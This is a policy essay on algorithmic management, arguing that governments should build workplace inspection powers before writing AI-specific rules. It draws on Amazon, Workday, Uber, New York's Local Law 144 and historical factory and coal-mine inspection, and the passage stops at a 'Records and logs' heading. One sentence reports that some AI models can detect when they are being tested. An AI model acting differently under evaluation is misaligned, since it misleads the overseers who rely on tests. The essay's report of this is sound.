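# Building inspection capacity for AI at work before writing the rules

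## AI at work and what regulators cannot see

Employers have long used software for time sheets and payroll. More recently they have given it parts of the manager's job, such as sorting applications, assigning tasks, monitoring and scoring work, setting pay and picking out workers for discipline. This newer use is called algorithmic management. Ride-hailing and delivery companies pioneered it, and Adams-Prassl's Oxford policy brief *Regulating AI at Work* traces its spread to shops, warehouses and hospitals. Public authorities know little about how algorithmic management affects workers because employers and software vendors hold the records.

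The definition is deliberately broad. The OECD counts any software that fully or partly automates managerial tasks, according to *Balanced Workforce* (2026), a paper on leasing staff between firms. Much of the trouble comes from simple rules, such as "deduct thirty minutes for lunch", that computer scientists would not call intelligent. Adams-Prassl warns that some of these tools may fall outside the EU AI Act's definition of AI.

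Usually one organisation, the provider, makes an AI system and another, the deployer, uses it. At work, the deployer is nearly always the employer. Uber is both provider and deployer. A shop that rents its hiring software is only a deployer, and may understand very little about the software.

### What employers use it for

Applicant screening has drawn more litigation than any other use of AI at work. Workday, a US company, sells hiring software with separate features for comparing a résumé with the job posting, measuring how well an application fits the vacancy, and bringing past applicants back to a recruiter's attention. Each customer switches these features on and configures them, according to the company's court filings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

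Other systems decide who does what, when and how fast. BT Group, the British telecoms company, built one to match repair technicians to jobs. The technicians helped to design it, and Adams-Prassl reports that BT got its savings while the technicians kept a say in their schedules. Amazon's warehouses are the harsher and better-known case. The main source on them is the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), which the majority staff wrote under Senator Bernie Sanders. One worker told the staff that a timer restarts each time he scans an item. He said he has to average 13 seconds or less between scans over the shift, and that stretching or going to the toilet counts against him.

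The same scans are used to score workers. A manager's message on one packer's screen told her that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour since six that morning and ranked eighth out of 63. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, records complaints that companies follow workers' locations off duty and check their phones for competitors' apps.

Setting pay is a newer use of this software outside the gig economy, but Uber shows what it can lead to. Uber used to take a fixed share of British drivers' fares, first 20 and later 25 per cent. Since early 2023 in London, software has set the passenger's price and the driver's fee separately for each trip, based on the place, the time of day, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

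The score can trigger discipline without anyone deciding on it. In Amazon jobs with numeric targets, the company's system automatically writes up the slowest five per cent of workers, and repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal.

AI assistants and agents are the newest kinds of AI at work. An assistant might draft a reply to a customer for a worker to check and send, while an agent would go on to issue the refund itself. Even the employer may not know which of these systems staff are using, because staff also use AI services on their personal accounts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a workshop participant on the difficulty of "not knowing who's using what systems where".

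### The limits of testing before release

Providers test their AI systems before selling them, which is useful for protecting workers, but Rao and colleagues explain why these tests fall short. Their report, AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, an AI agent may do the same task differently the second time, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Someone therefore has to monitor systems in use, but the report concludes that the best practices, validated methods and even common terms for doing so are "nascent".

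One obstacle is establishing ground truth. For a machine-learning engineer, this means the right answer against which to check a system's output. Rao and colleagues found that for systems in use, such answers often come late, are expensive or do not exist. For a labour regulator, ground truth is broader. It means what happened to workers, established independently of what the employer or the vendor says. The NIST report gathers practitioners' opinions, so it does not measure how well any monitoring method performs. It also covers only the AI system and the parts around it, not effects on society. The people who run these systems have yet to agree on how to monitor the software, and monitoring what happens to workers is an additional task.

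### Who holds the evidence of harm

**Injury** is the harm with the most evidence, and nearly all of that evidence comes from inside one company. Amazon's injury rate fell 40 per cent below its 2019 level early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and the company set up a team, Project Soteria, to find out why. The team used about four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 variables. It found that injuries rose with the rate of work, and that in some warehouses a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for working too slowly. The team asked to keep a pandemic pause on such write-ups, but senior managers refused.

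Amazon disputes this account. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* quotes its spokesperson as saying that a second team had reviewed the methods and findings and "determined they weren't valid". Amazon also accused the committee of trying to "twist" information to fit a false narrative. The cause of the doubling could also run partly the other way, if a packer whose back already hurts slows down, is written up and only then reports the injury. Checking this would take the full data, which the committee did not have. In eighteen months Amazon gave it 285 documents, nearly half of them training material for first-aid staff, while workers supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos. Official returns do not fill the gap either. An interim report by the Senate HELP Committee put Amazon's total injury rate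 during a peak period in 2019 at just under 45 per 100 workers, a count that includes injuries the company need not disclose to the federal safety agency, OSHA.

After inspections, Washington State's labour department cited Amazon four times, over three sites, for a dangerous pace of work. A judge threw out the citations in July 2024, for lack of evidence according to the company's statement in Claims Journal (2024). Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* reported that Amazon won again on review that autumn and that the department said it would go to the superior court. An outsider cannot tell from the rulings alone whether the pace did not cause the injuries or the department failed to prove that it did. A test before release would not have helped, because a timer that counts seconds correctly would pass. The harm comes from the target the employer sets,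 together with the height of the shelf and the length of the shift.

**Wrong pay** is hard to check from a payslip, which shows the result but not how the software reached it. Oregon's state employees won a $15 million settlement over wage errors that followed the introduction of Workday's payroll system. Hospital workers at Yale New Haven Health alleged that their employer rounded their hours and deducted meal breaks they had not taken. Both cases appear in *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages*, a Federation of American Scientists memo to US states. Investigators can already get payslips, schedules and time records. They rarely see the software's log (its record of inputs, outputs and decisions) or the history of which pay rules were in force on which day, which the employer and the payroll vendor keep. The vendor's own tests will show correct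 arithmetic, because the error comes later, from the settings a customer chooses at installation.

Uber's drivers cannot work out the company's share of a fare, because the app does not show them what the passenger paid. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses records obtained under data-protection law, which lets people in Britain demand a copy of the data that a company holds on them. A non-profit, Worker Info Exchange, made the requests for 258 drivers. Each driver's data came in 40 to 45 disorderly files, and together the files covered 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. In the year after the new pricing, Uber's median share rose, average hourly pay fell, and drivers spent more time waiting unpaid. On some trips Uber's share reached 50 per cent, though the company has said that high shares on single trips even out over a week. The figures are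 a poor guide to the average British driver, because the drivers were volunteers with links to a campaigning group and a comparison of before and after cannot rule out other changes in the London market. They are still much better than anything a regulator could have got from testing the pricing model beforehand, because a driver's earnings depend on how many other drivers are out and how they respond to the prices.

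**Discrimination** claims show how plaintiffs can fail to get evidence from either an AI system's provider or the employers that deploy it. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that in May 2025 a federal court in California let job applicants aged 40 and over proceed together against Workday, over the use of its AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". More than 15,000 people have joined. A year later the plaintiffs asked for the applicant data and Workday's own bias tests, and the court refused both. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that the court found Workday did not control the applicant data because its contracts leave ownership with its customers. The bias tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had picked the data for them in order to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's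 *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that some subpoenaed employers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group. It argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data they obtained did not include ages. These are Workday's claims, and the judge will hear them on 9 March 2027. A test for bias clearly exists, but nobody outside can read it. Even if it were public, it would describe how the tool performed on data that lawyers had selected, while applicants encountered the tool as hundreds of employers had configured it, with a recruiter involved at some later stage.

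In **unfair dismissal** cases, the dispute is often about whether any person looked at the decision. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* reports that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, has resolved that platform workers should be able to ask for human intervention when a company refuses payment, suspends them or closes their account. To check whether that happens, an official would want the log of when the system raised the flag and when the manager approved it, since the gap could be four seconds or a day. Only the employer or the platform has that log. A provider can measure how often its model flags the wrong person, but it cannot know beforehand whether managers will read the flags or just click through them.

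**Stress** is different because workers themselves hold the evidence. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025), a review of the research, finds that many workers report less control and more uncertainty about what their employer expects, though some value the apparent objectivity of algorithmic management. An Amazon worker told the Senate staff, "There's an existential dread about rate when you don't know what it is." Such testimony is vivid, but people who answer a senator's call for stories are unlikely to be a fair sample. A laboratory test would miss this stress, because it doesn't include a worker who needs the job to pay her rent.

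**Lost jobs** are the hardest effect of AI at work to trace, because the evidence is scattered over thousands of payrolls and only the employer knows why a post stayed empty. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, reviews evidence that industrial robots reduced jobs and wages in the American districts most exposed to them, while in Germany total local employment held up because services grew and fewer young people entered manufacturing. National averages can thus hide concentrated harm. Testing a model shows which tasks it can do, but whether an employer then dismisses staff, sells more or stops hiring beginners depends on its market and on who has a say in the decision.

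### Older ways of finding out

Governments had a similar problem with factories, and they developed several ways to find out what happened inside. In a field inspection, a public official visits a workplace with legal authority to observe, take records and question people. An inspectorate is the public body that employs these officials. A social survey is a systematic study of how a population lives or works. Private investigators, who had no power to compel anyone, made the first ones. A labour statistics bureau is a public office that collects and publishes figures on work and leaves enforcement to others.

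Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors under the Factory Act of 1833. Massachusetts opened a labour statistics bureau in 1869, and the US federal government followed in 1884. The great social surveys began in about 1886 with the shipowner Charles Booth's inquiry into poverty in London and continued until 1914. In 1947 the ILO adopted a convention that requires states that ratify it to maintain labour inspection in industry. In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which is usually counted as the first AI hiring law because it required employers to have their screening software audited for bias, although Illinois had already regulated the AI analysis of video interviews. The New York law carries fines of up to $1,500 a day per violation, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

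### Which should come first

New York wrote its rule before anyone had visited the city's workplaces to see how employers used the software. Governments could instead build up inspection and surveys before they write AI-specific rules, meaning legal requirements for AI systems as such. The case for doing so is roughly that a legislature that cannot see the harm is likely to regulate the wrong thing.

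Existing law would still cover workers while regulators build inspection capacity. Rules on safety, wages, privacy and discrimination bind an employer whether a foreman or a program makes the decision. The Workday plaintiffs rely on an age-discrimination statute from 1967. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to use their existing wage powers against faulty payroll software and to treat its logs as payroll records. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot cite their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

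Existing law does have gaps. Workday argues that the 1967 act does not protect job applicants from apparently neutral practices that disadvantage older people. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, while the California district court took the opposite one in 2017. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital platforms but not those in ordinary jobs. Inspectors cannot close gaps like these; only a legislature or a higher court can. Adams-Prassl makes a different complaint, that discrimination law acts after the harm and claimants often cannot get the evidence to prove their case. An official with the right to inspect the employer's records might be able to get that evidence for them.

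## Rules without inspectors and inspectors without rules

Most people who argue that governments should build capacity before writing AI rules are thinking about AI developers. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), then at Cambridge University and the AI developer Anthropic respectively, made the case early in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They wrote that AI keeps surprising governments because governments have no regular source of information about it and rely on occasional meetings of experts. They proposed that governments measure AI routinely, as they already measure inflation and road traffic. Officials would test products on the market for bias, track which industries were buying AI and record cases of harm. As an example, they cited a 2019 NIST test of more than a hundred face recognition systems, which found that accuracy varied considerably between demographic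 groups. They wanted governments to own the core of this work, because officials who do the measuring learn the technology and can advise colleagues who make policy. Without such monitoring, they predicted "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue for something similar from four premises. AI that changes society as much as farming or industry did could plausibly arrive within ten years. Nobody can yet say what such systems will do, or how to get the benefits without the harms. A technology with military uses will eventually bring some government oversight. The institutions needed to oversee it well take years to build. They conclude that governments should hold off on heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on being able to regulate later.

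Their evidence against detailed early rules is a handful of cases. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made the act mostly obsolete almost at once. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They argue that capacity takes years to build because experts are scarce and because secure testing and flexible legal powers take time to set up, but they give no measurements.

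Neither text is about factory-style inspection. Whittlestone and Clark say in a footnote that governments should not seek more information than an ordinary customer could get, which would rule out Uber's pricing log. Winter and Bullock write mainly about the few companies that train the most powerful models. They want reporting duties, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and better hiring, none of which involves officials inspecting workplaces such as warehouses.

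Part of their argument still applies to workplaces. Employers already use the software in question, so the argument doesn't depend here on whether AI will transform society within ten years. It depends on whether lawmakers who know little write bad rules and whether learning more takes long, and there is a good deal of history on both. Winter and Bullock also consider the objection that officials with new powers will find uses for them, which applies to inspectors as much as to AI offices. They answer that elected bodies should supervise the officials, and that powers to gather information are hard to abuse. The second answer is weaker for workplaces, since an inspector's visit takes up an employer's time and may expose workers' personal data.

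Building inspection capacity first still requires some legislation, because inspectors need a statute that authorizes them to enter workplaces, but the rules about what employers may do with AI can wait.

### Britain before 1833

Britain had factory rules without professional inspectors for three decades. The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802 limited apprentices in cotton and woollen mills to twelve hours' work a day, and required owners to whitewash the walls, let in fresh air and give the children some schooling. Local magistrates were supposed to appoint two unpaid visitors for the mills, a magistrate and a clergyman, but many districts never appointed any. An Act of 1819 barred children under nine from cotton mills and set a twelve-hour limit for those under sixteen, but did not provide for visitors.

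Enforcement then depended on someone taking a complaint to a magistrate. The people who knew about the overwork were the children, their parents, who needed the wages, and the overlookers, who worked for the owner. In a mill town the magistrate might own a mill himself. Parliament implicitly acknowledged this problem in 1825, when it stopped mill owners and their fathers and sons from hearing such cases. Karl Marx, a partisan critic, wrote in *Capital* that Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 without voting a penny to carry them out.

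The Factory Act of 1833 created the four paid inspectors, but it also tightened the limits on children's hours and extended them to most other textile mills, so any improvement after 1833 can't be credited to the inspectors alone. The earlier decades are better evidence for a narrower point, that a rule relying on complaints will do little if the people who could complain depend on the employer or don't know that anyone has broken the rule.

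### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 bans the use of an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless the employer has had it audited for bias within the past year and has given the required notices, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website.

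Under DCWP's rules, software counts as such a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. The law might therefore cover only one of two employers that use the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and does not have to tell anyone if it decides it is not.

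Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law a few months after it came into force in July 2023. They had 155 Cornell students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 audits and 12 notices. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and because the students did not submit applications, they could not have seen notices sent only after someone applies. Those limits might change the figures a little, but they seem unlikely to raise the share of employers with audits or notices from about five per cent to a majority.

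The low numbers are hard to interpret because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website does not use such a tool, has never heard of the law, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or has an audit it would rather not publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the team's behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

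The published audits looked suspiciously good. US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to spot possible discrimination. It divides the share of each group that gets through a hiring stage by the share of the most successful group, and a ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study had said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Employers had a reason to withhold bad results. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, but publishing a low ratio helps anyone suing the company under federal discrimination law.

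In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Hundreds of hours of searching produced 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about two per cent of the Fortune 500. More than half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so by then bad results were reaching the public. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, which counted individual ratios rather than audits. Some of the audits had little to do with actual hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and in one case the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function. The law also lets several employers pool their data, so a company could post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants.

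Missing data was the bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and those applicants were left out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose that s of the n known applicants from a group get through, and that x other applicants did not state their group. If all x belonged to that group, its true selection rate could be anything from s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x). For example, if 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Now suppose that 50 more people applied without giving their sex, and that all were women. If the software rejected them all, the women's rate falls to 40/150 and the ratio to about 0.53. If it passed them all, the ratio rises to 1.2.

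In audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues say this is the extreme case. If the unknown applicants divided between the groups as the known ones did, the figure falls to 28 per cent. An audit can therefore comply with the law and still leave the reader unable to tell whether the tool discriminates.

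DCWP might have sorted some of this out, but it did little checking. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) summarises the main finding, that DCWP had not designed or put into practice an effective system of enforcement. Few complaints came in, and DCWP had not asked why. When the auditors tested the complaints process by calling the city's 311 hotline, three quarters of their calls were misdirected and never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

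DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP's reviewers had a workbook for such checks and an arrangement with the city's technology office for expert help, but had used neither. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that DCWP took the 32 names from the work of the Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union researchers. All 32 had already published something, so the review left out the several hundred employers with nothing on their websites, where the worst breaches would presumably be.

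DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. Under this law, nobody could have had that evidence without seeking it out. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and software demonstrations. It declined to find out why so few people complain or to set up a way to look for violations that doesn't depend on complaints. The Comptroller's 17 cases remain potential violations because no court or agency has ruled on them. Timko and Schmidt also have an interest in stricter enforcement, since their firm sells these bias audits, but the two law firms' accounts agree with theirs on the main findings.

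New York is therefore not a pure case of rules without inspectors. Wright and colleagues say that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller thought such enforcement was allowed but rarely used. Either way, officials rarely visited employers. An official who spent an afternoon with a recruiter could probably have established whether the software's score outweighed every other factor, which determines whether the law applies.

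I suspect that visits before 2021 would have improved the law in part. They would have shown that most employers rent these tools and that neither they nor their auditors can usually get the vendor's data, yet the council put the whole duty on employers. But the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere, and Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying helped to narrow the definition. Better facts would not have removed either obstacle. The city ordered the missing inquiry in 2026, when New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) required a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. DCWP has also gained money, staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

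The case gives some support to Winter and Bullock's claim about lead times. Three and a half years after the council passed the law, DCWP still could not enforce it properly. It is unclear how much of that time the work needed, because DCWP does not seem to have been trying very hard for much of it.

### Rules that did not fit the machinery

A city or state can have inspectors and still write a rule that does not work. New York State's factory act of 1886 required hatches that opened and closed automatically over elevator holes. The hatches did not work well at the speed most elevators ran, and many employers refused to fit them. The inspectors could see the problem but had to enforce the act as written, according to *Inspection, Enforcement, Compliance*, the US Department of Labor's history of the early state inspectorates. But leaving the holes open was dangerous, because an open elevator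 hole acts as a chimney in a fire. The solution turned out to be a fully enclosed shaft, which the act had not mentioned.

The legislature had required a specific device instead of the result it wanted. If elevators already ran that fast in 1886, a few factory visits before the law was written would have exposed the mistake. If they sped up afterwards, earlier inspections could not have helped, and the state needed a way to revise the rule using inspectors' reports. It is unclear from the Department of Labor's account which happened.

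Legislators of the period often wrote safety rules with little idea of what went on in factories. The critic Leonard Hatch noticed in 1911 that state after state began its list of dangers with "vats and pans", and concluded that legislatures were copying one another. The economist John R. Commons and the reformer John B. Andrews described one state's law that required employers to remove poisonous fumes arising from manufacturing. The law did not apply when two men died of fumes while varnishing the inside of brewery vats, because varnishing was maintenance. A law about AI in "hiring" could similarly fail to cover a tool that ranks staff for redundancy.

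Vague laws had their own problem, which is a reason not to leave everything to inspectors. The most common kind of factory law told employers to provide "suitable" or "reasonable" guards and let the inspector decide what that meant. Many employers did nothing until the inspector came, in case he rejected whatever they had bought. John and Irene Andrews complained in 1911 that this meant "convincing employers one by one, until the state is covered", according to the Department of Labor's *Critique of State Action*. Inspectors in Massachusetts sometimes took two years to cover their districts.

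### Inspectors who could only ask

Two states came close to having inspectors without rules. Minnesota's 1887 law required the state's labour statistics bureau to examine safety and health in factories but gave it almost no enforcement power. The bureau said that an inspector must at first "rely more upon reason than upon the power of penalties". Its inspector claimed that employers followed his suggestions as readily as employers elsewhere followed legal orders.

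Indiana ended up by accident with an inspector who could not rely on his rules. Its factory act of 1897 covered all workers, but its title mentioned only women and children, and the state constitution required a law's title to express its subject. The inspector, Daniel McAbee, realised that the act might not stand up in court, so he acted cautiously. In his first year he asked employers to put up fire escapes, install exhaust fans and shield flywheels. His requests had no legal force, but employers met about 88 per cent of them. Small employers, whom the act did not cover, also invited him in. In 1899 the legislature passed a corrected act and gave him a department.

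The 88 per cent appears to come from McAbee himself, and there is no sign that anyone checked it. He was asking the legislature for a better law at the time, and a good first year helped his case. The figure also counts requests, so a shielded flywheel counts the same as a new fire escape. Some employers may have complied only because they didn't know the act was doubtful. The Minnesota claim is weaker still, since it has no number. Guards might also not stay in place after an inspection. In one Minnesota furniture factory, the owner fitted guards to his buzz saws at the inspector's suggestion, but the workmen insisted on taking them off. Within a week one of the men had lost several fingers, and the guards were put back.

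Connecticut has better figures, though they don't isolate the effect of inspection. Inspectors there had to refer violations to the state attorney, an arrangement the political scientist Alba Edwards called a "dead letter". Even so, the share of inspected factories breaking the law fell from an average of 50 per cent in 1887–95 to 18 per cent in 1897–1905, while the number of inspections rose from 250 a year to almost 2,000. Orders to guard machinery fell from 1.09 per factory visited in 1890 to 0.05 in 1905. Machine makers deserve part of the credit, since Edwards reported that by 1907 most new machinery came with guards already fitted.

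The inspectors may have contributed to that as well. Manufacturers in New York began to demand safe machines from their suppliers, and a Cincinnati company advertised its shaft collars by warning customers that state inspectors were throwing out the old kind. If something similar happened with hiring or payroll software, visits to a few hundred employers could change a product that thousands of others use.

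Employers had several reasons to do what an inspector asked even when he could not compel them. Some of the changes paid for themselves, which the Department of Labor credits to lower staff turnover, better morale and higher output. One Indiana woodworking plant powered its whole works by burning the dust from its new exhaust system. Inspectors also knew things that owners didn't. A Wisconsin baker greeted one with "You are just the man I wish to consult", and the Missouri inspector carried ideas from one workshop to the next, according to the department's history. Employers in Pennsylvania did not much mind a standard as long as their competitors had to meet it too, although this reason applies only where a standard exists. Finally, an inspector with no power to punish may return the next year with a law, as McAbee did.

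Employers stopped cooperating when the fix was expensive and the benefit went to the workers. An inspector at a Wisconsin match factory found dipping rooms full of fumes from poisonous liquid phosphorus. The operators objected to the cost of fixing this, and he "left without expecting to see the changes made". In New York, where inspectors did have legal powers, some employers put off repairs until a second visit, which they knew might not come for a year or more.

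AI at work has cases of both kinds. A hospital whose payroll software deducts lunch breaks that nurses never took might be glad to hear about the problem from an inspector before it faces legal action. A company that has set a punishing pace of work because it is profitable would probably be less receptive. Amazon's senior managers rejected the recommendations of their own Project Soteria team, and they would probably have rejected the same advice from an inspector with no powers.

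### Coal mines

Two governments deliberately sent inspectors into coal mines without giving them safety rules to enforce. Britain's Coal Mines Inspection Act of 1850 provided for four inspectors to cover every coalfield in the country. They could enter and examine mines, and owners had to show them plans of the workings and report fatal accidents. An inspector who found a danger could write to the owner and the Home Secretary but could do nothing more. In 1855 Parliament replaced the Act with one that had seven general rules, on ventilation, the fencing of shafts, signals and similar matters. Each colliery also had to draw up its own special rules for the Home Secretary's approval, and breaking either kind of rule could bring a penalty.

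People who favour inspecting first would like to see this sequence repeated with AI. It is hard to say how much the 1855 rules owed to the inspectors, because parliamentary committees were also taking evidence and newspapers kept reporting explosions. The sequence also took five years, during which about a thousand people a year died in British coal mines. Critics of inspecting first object that gathering evidence delays protection, and the 1855 rules would probably have saved some of these people, though nobody can say how many.

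The United States took longer. A series of explosions in 1940 killed more than two hundred miners, and in 1941 Congress gave the federal Bureau of Mines the right to enter and inspect coal mines and publish what it found. The act contained no safety standards, and the inspectors could not order an owner to change anything.

Federal inspectors first visited the Centralia No. 5 mine in Illinois in 1942. They found thick, explosive coal dust and recommended spreading crushed rock over it to keep an explosion from spreading. They came back, found the dust again and recommended the same thing. On 25 March 1947 the dust exploded and killed 111 men.

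The facts are messier than the story people often tell, in which the disaster proves that inspection without enforcement is useless. Illinois had its own mining law and a state inspector, Driscoll Scanlan, who had been reporting the same dust since 1942. His department in Springfield forwarded his reports to the company with a routine covering letter and did nothing else. In March 1946 four officers of the miners' union local wrote to the governor and asked him to "please save our lives". Three of the four died in the explosion. By the time of the explosion, the federal government was also nominally running the mine. It had seized the industry during a strike in 1946, and its agreement with the union included a federal safety code. The reporter John Bartlow Martin described much of this in *Harper's Magazine* in 1948 and called it a disaster that no one stopped.

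By 1947, Centralia had rules and inspectors, and the inspectors were right, but nobody had both the power and the will to close the mine. The 1941 act made this worse in one respect, because nobody had to reply to a federal report, so it could be filed and ignored. After the Centralia disaster, Congress had the Bureau draw up a safety code, but again without any power to enforce it. In December 1951, an explosion at another Illinois mine, Orient No. 2, killed 119 men. Congress did not let federal inspectors order miners out of a mine in imminent danger until 1952.

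An inspectorate for AI at work would start with more power than the Bureau of Mines had in 1941, because existing wage law would let it demand back pay when payroll software undercounts workers' hours. With a dangerous pace of work, its position would be much closer to the Bureau's position on coal dust. Washington State officials inspected Amazon's warehouses and cited the company, but lost the case. Until a legislature or a higher court settles what counts as too fast, an inspector who finds a dangerous pace can do little more than record it. Whoever sets up the inspectorate should therefore decide at the start who must respond to such reports, how soon, and whether an inspector can stop the work in the meantime.

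## Legal powers to enter, obtain records and question workers

The federal inspectors at Centralia could enter the mine and publish what they found, but they could not order anyone to clean up the dust. A legislature that sets up an inspectorate has to decide separately whether its officials may enter without notice, take documents, question workers in private, stop dangerous work and publish their findings. Algorithmic management complicates each decision because the software usually runs on servers that the provider owns or rents from a cloud company, while the inspector is in a warehouse in another city.

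### Entry without notice

The *Factories Act 1833* let Britain's first four factory inspectors enter any mill it covered, at any hour of the day or night when the mill was working. Their assistants, called superintendents, could enter the schoolroom and the counting-house but not the rooms where manufacturing took place, so they could not check who was at the machines. The *Factories Act 1844* renamed them sub-inspectors and opened every part of the factory to them. It also let them enter by day any place they had reason to believe was a factory, which is useful when an owner denies running one.

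The ILO's *Labour Inspection Convention, 1947 (No. 81)* has very similar wording. Inspectors may enter any workplace liable to inspection "freely and without previous notice". They may also enter, by day, any premises they reasonably believe to be liable. According to the ILO, 145 countries had ratified the convention by May 2016, but the United States had not. The convention allows governments to exempt transport businesses, which a government could perhaps use to leave out ride-hailing and delivery companies, where algorithmic management began.

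The American doctor Alice Hamilton showed that an investigator can get results without a right of entry. She surveyed lead poisoning for the state of Illinois in 1910, then studied lead and other industrial poisons for the federal Bureau of Labor. In her memoir, *Exploring the Dangerous Trades* (1943), she recalled that she could enter a plant only if the employer let her in, so she searched hospital records and visited sick men at home. When Edward Cornish of the National Lead Company doubted that his Chicago works was poisoning its men, she brought him the records of 22 cases serious enough for hospital treatment, and he agreed to make changes.

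Hamilton's method worked because men with severe lead poisoning saw doctors, which left a medical record. A job applicant rejected by a program has no such record and may not know that a program was involved. Hamilton also relied on Cornish's cooperation, which he could have refused.

American safety inspectors now have a right of entry, but an employer can make them get a warrant first. On 11 September 1975 an OSHA inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Bill Barlow, who ran it, asked whether anyone had complained, and the inspector told him that nobody had and that the business had come up in OSHA's selection process. Barlow refused to let him in without a warrant, which the inspector did not have. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled for Barlow by five to three, holding that the Fourth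 Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from searches without a warrant.

The ruling still lets OSHA get a warrant without showing that an employer has probably broken the law. The agency has to show that a neutral plan selected the workplace, for example one based on how many people work in each industry in the area. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the employer, so that the inspector can return unannounced. A Justice Department brief describes later cases in which federal courts upheld warrants of this kind, including one for a steel company that OSHA had picked at random. The majority expected most employers to let inspectors in without a warrant, but acknowledged that the ruling might encourage refusals. The three dissenters thought routine inspections were reasonable without a warrant.

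The ruling makes an exception for businesses that the government has long supervised closely, such as liquor and firearms dealers, who have to accept searches without a warrant. An employer who rents scheduling software has no such history, so an AI inspectorate in the United States should expect to need warrants.

When an employer refuses entry, the main problem is delay. Barlow's first refused an inspection two years and eight months before the ruling, and OSHA had still not inspected the business when the ruling came. With software, even a day could matter, because a manager can lower a punishing target in a minute and raise it again after the inspector leaves. Legislators could make it an offence to change settings or delete logs once an inspector has asked to enter.

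When the software runs elsewhere, inspectors who enter a workplace can still see what appears on workers' screens and how long a recruiter looks at a score before rejecting someone, but not how the software arrived at the score. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, can inspect companies' premises unannounced, and the AI Act allows them to carry out some of these checks remotely. But their powers of entry stop at the border, and many providers are based in California.

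Home working creates another gap, since an employer can monitor a worker's keystrokes at home. The UK Parliament's *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* already restricted inspectors' entry to dwellings, and legislators would be right to keep such limits. Inspectors can investigate this kind of monitoring better through the employer's records than by visiting the worker's home.

### Records and logs

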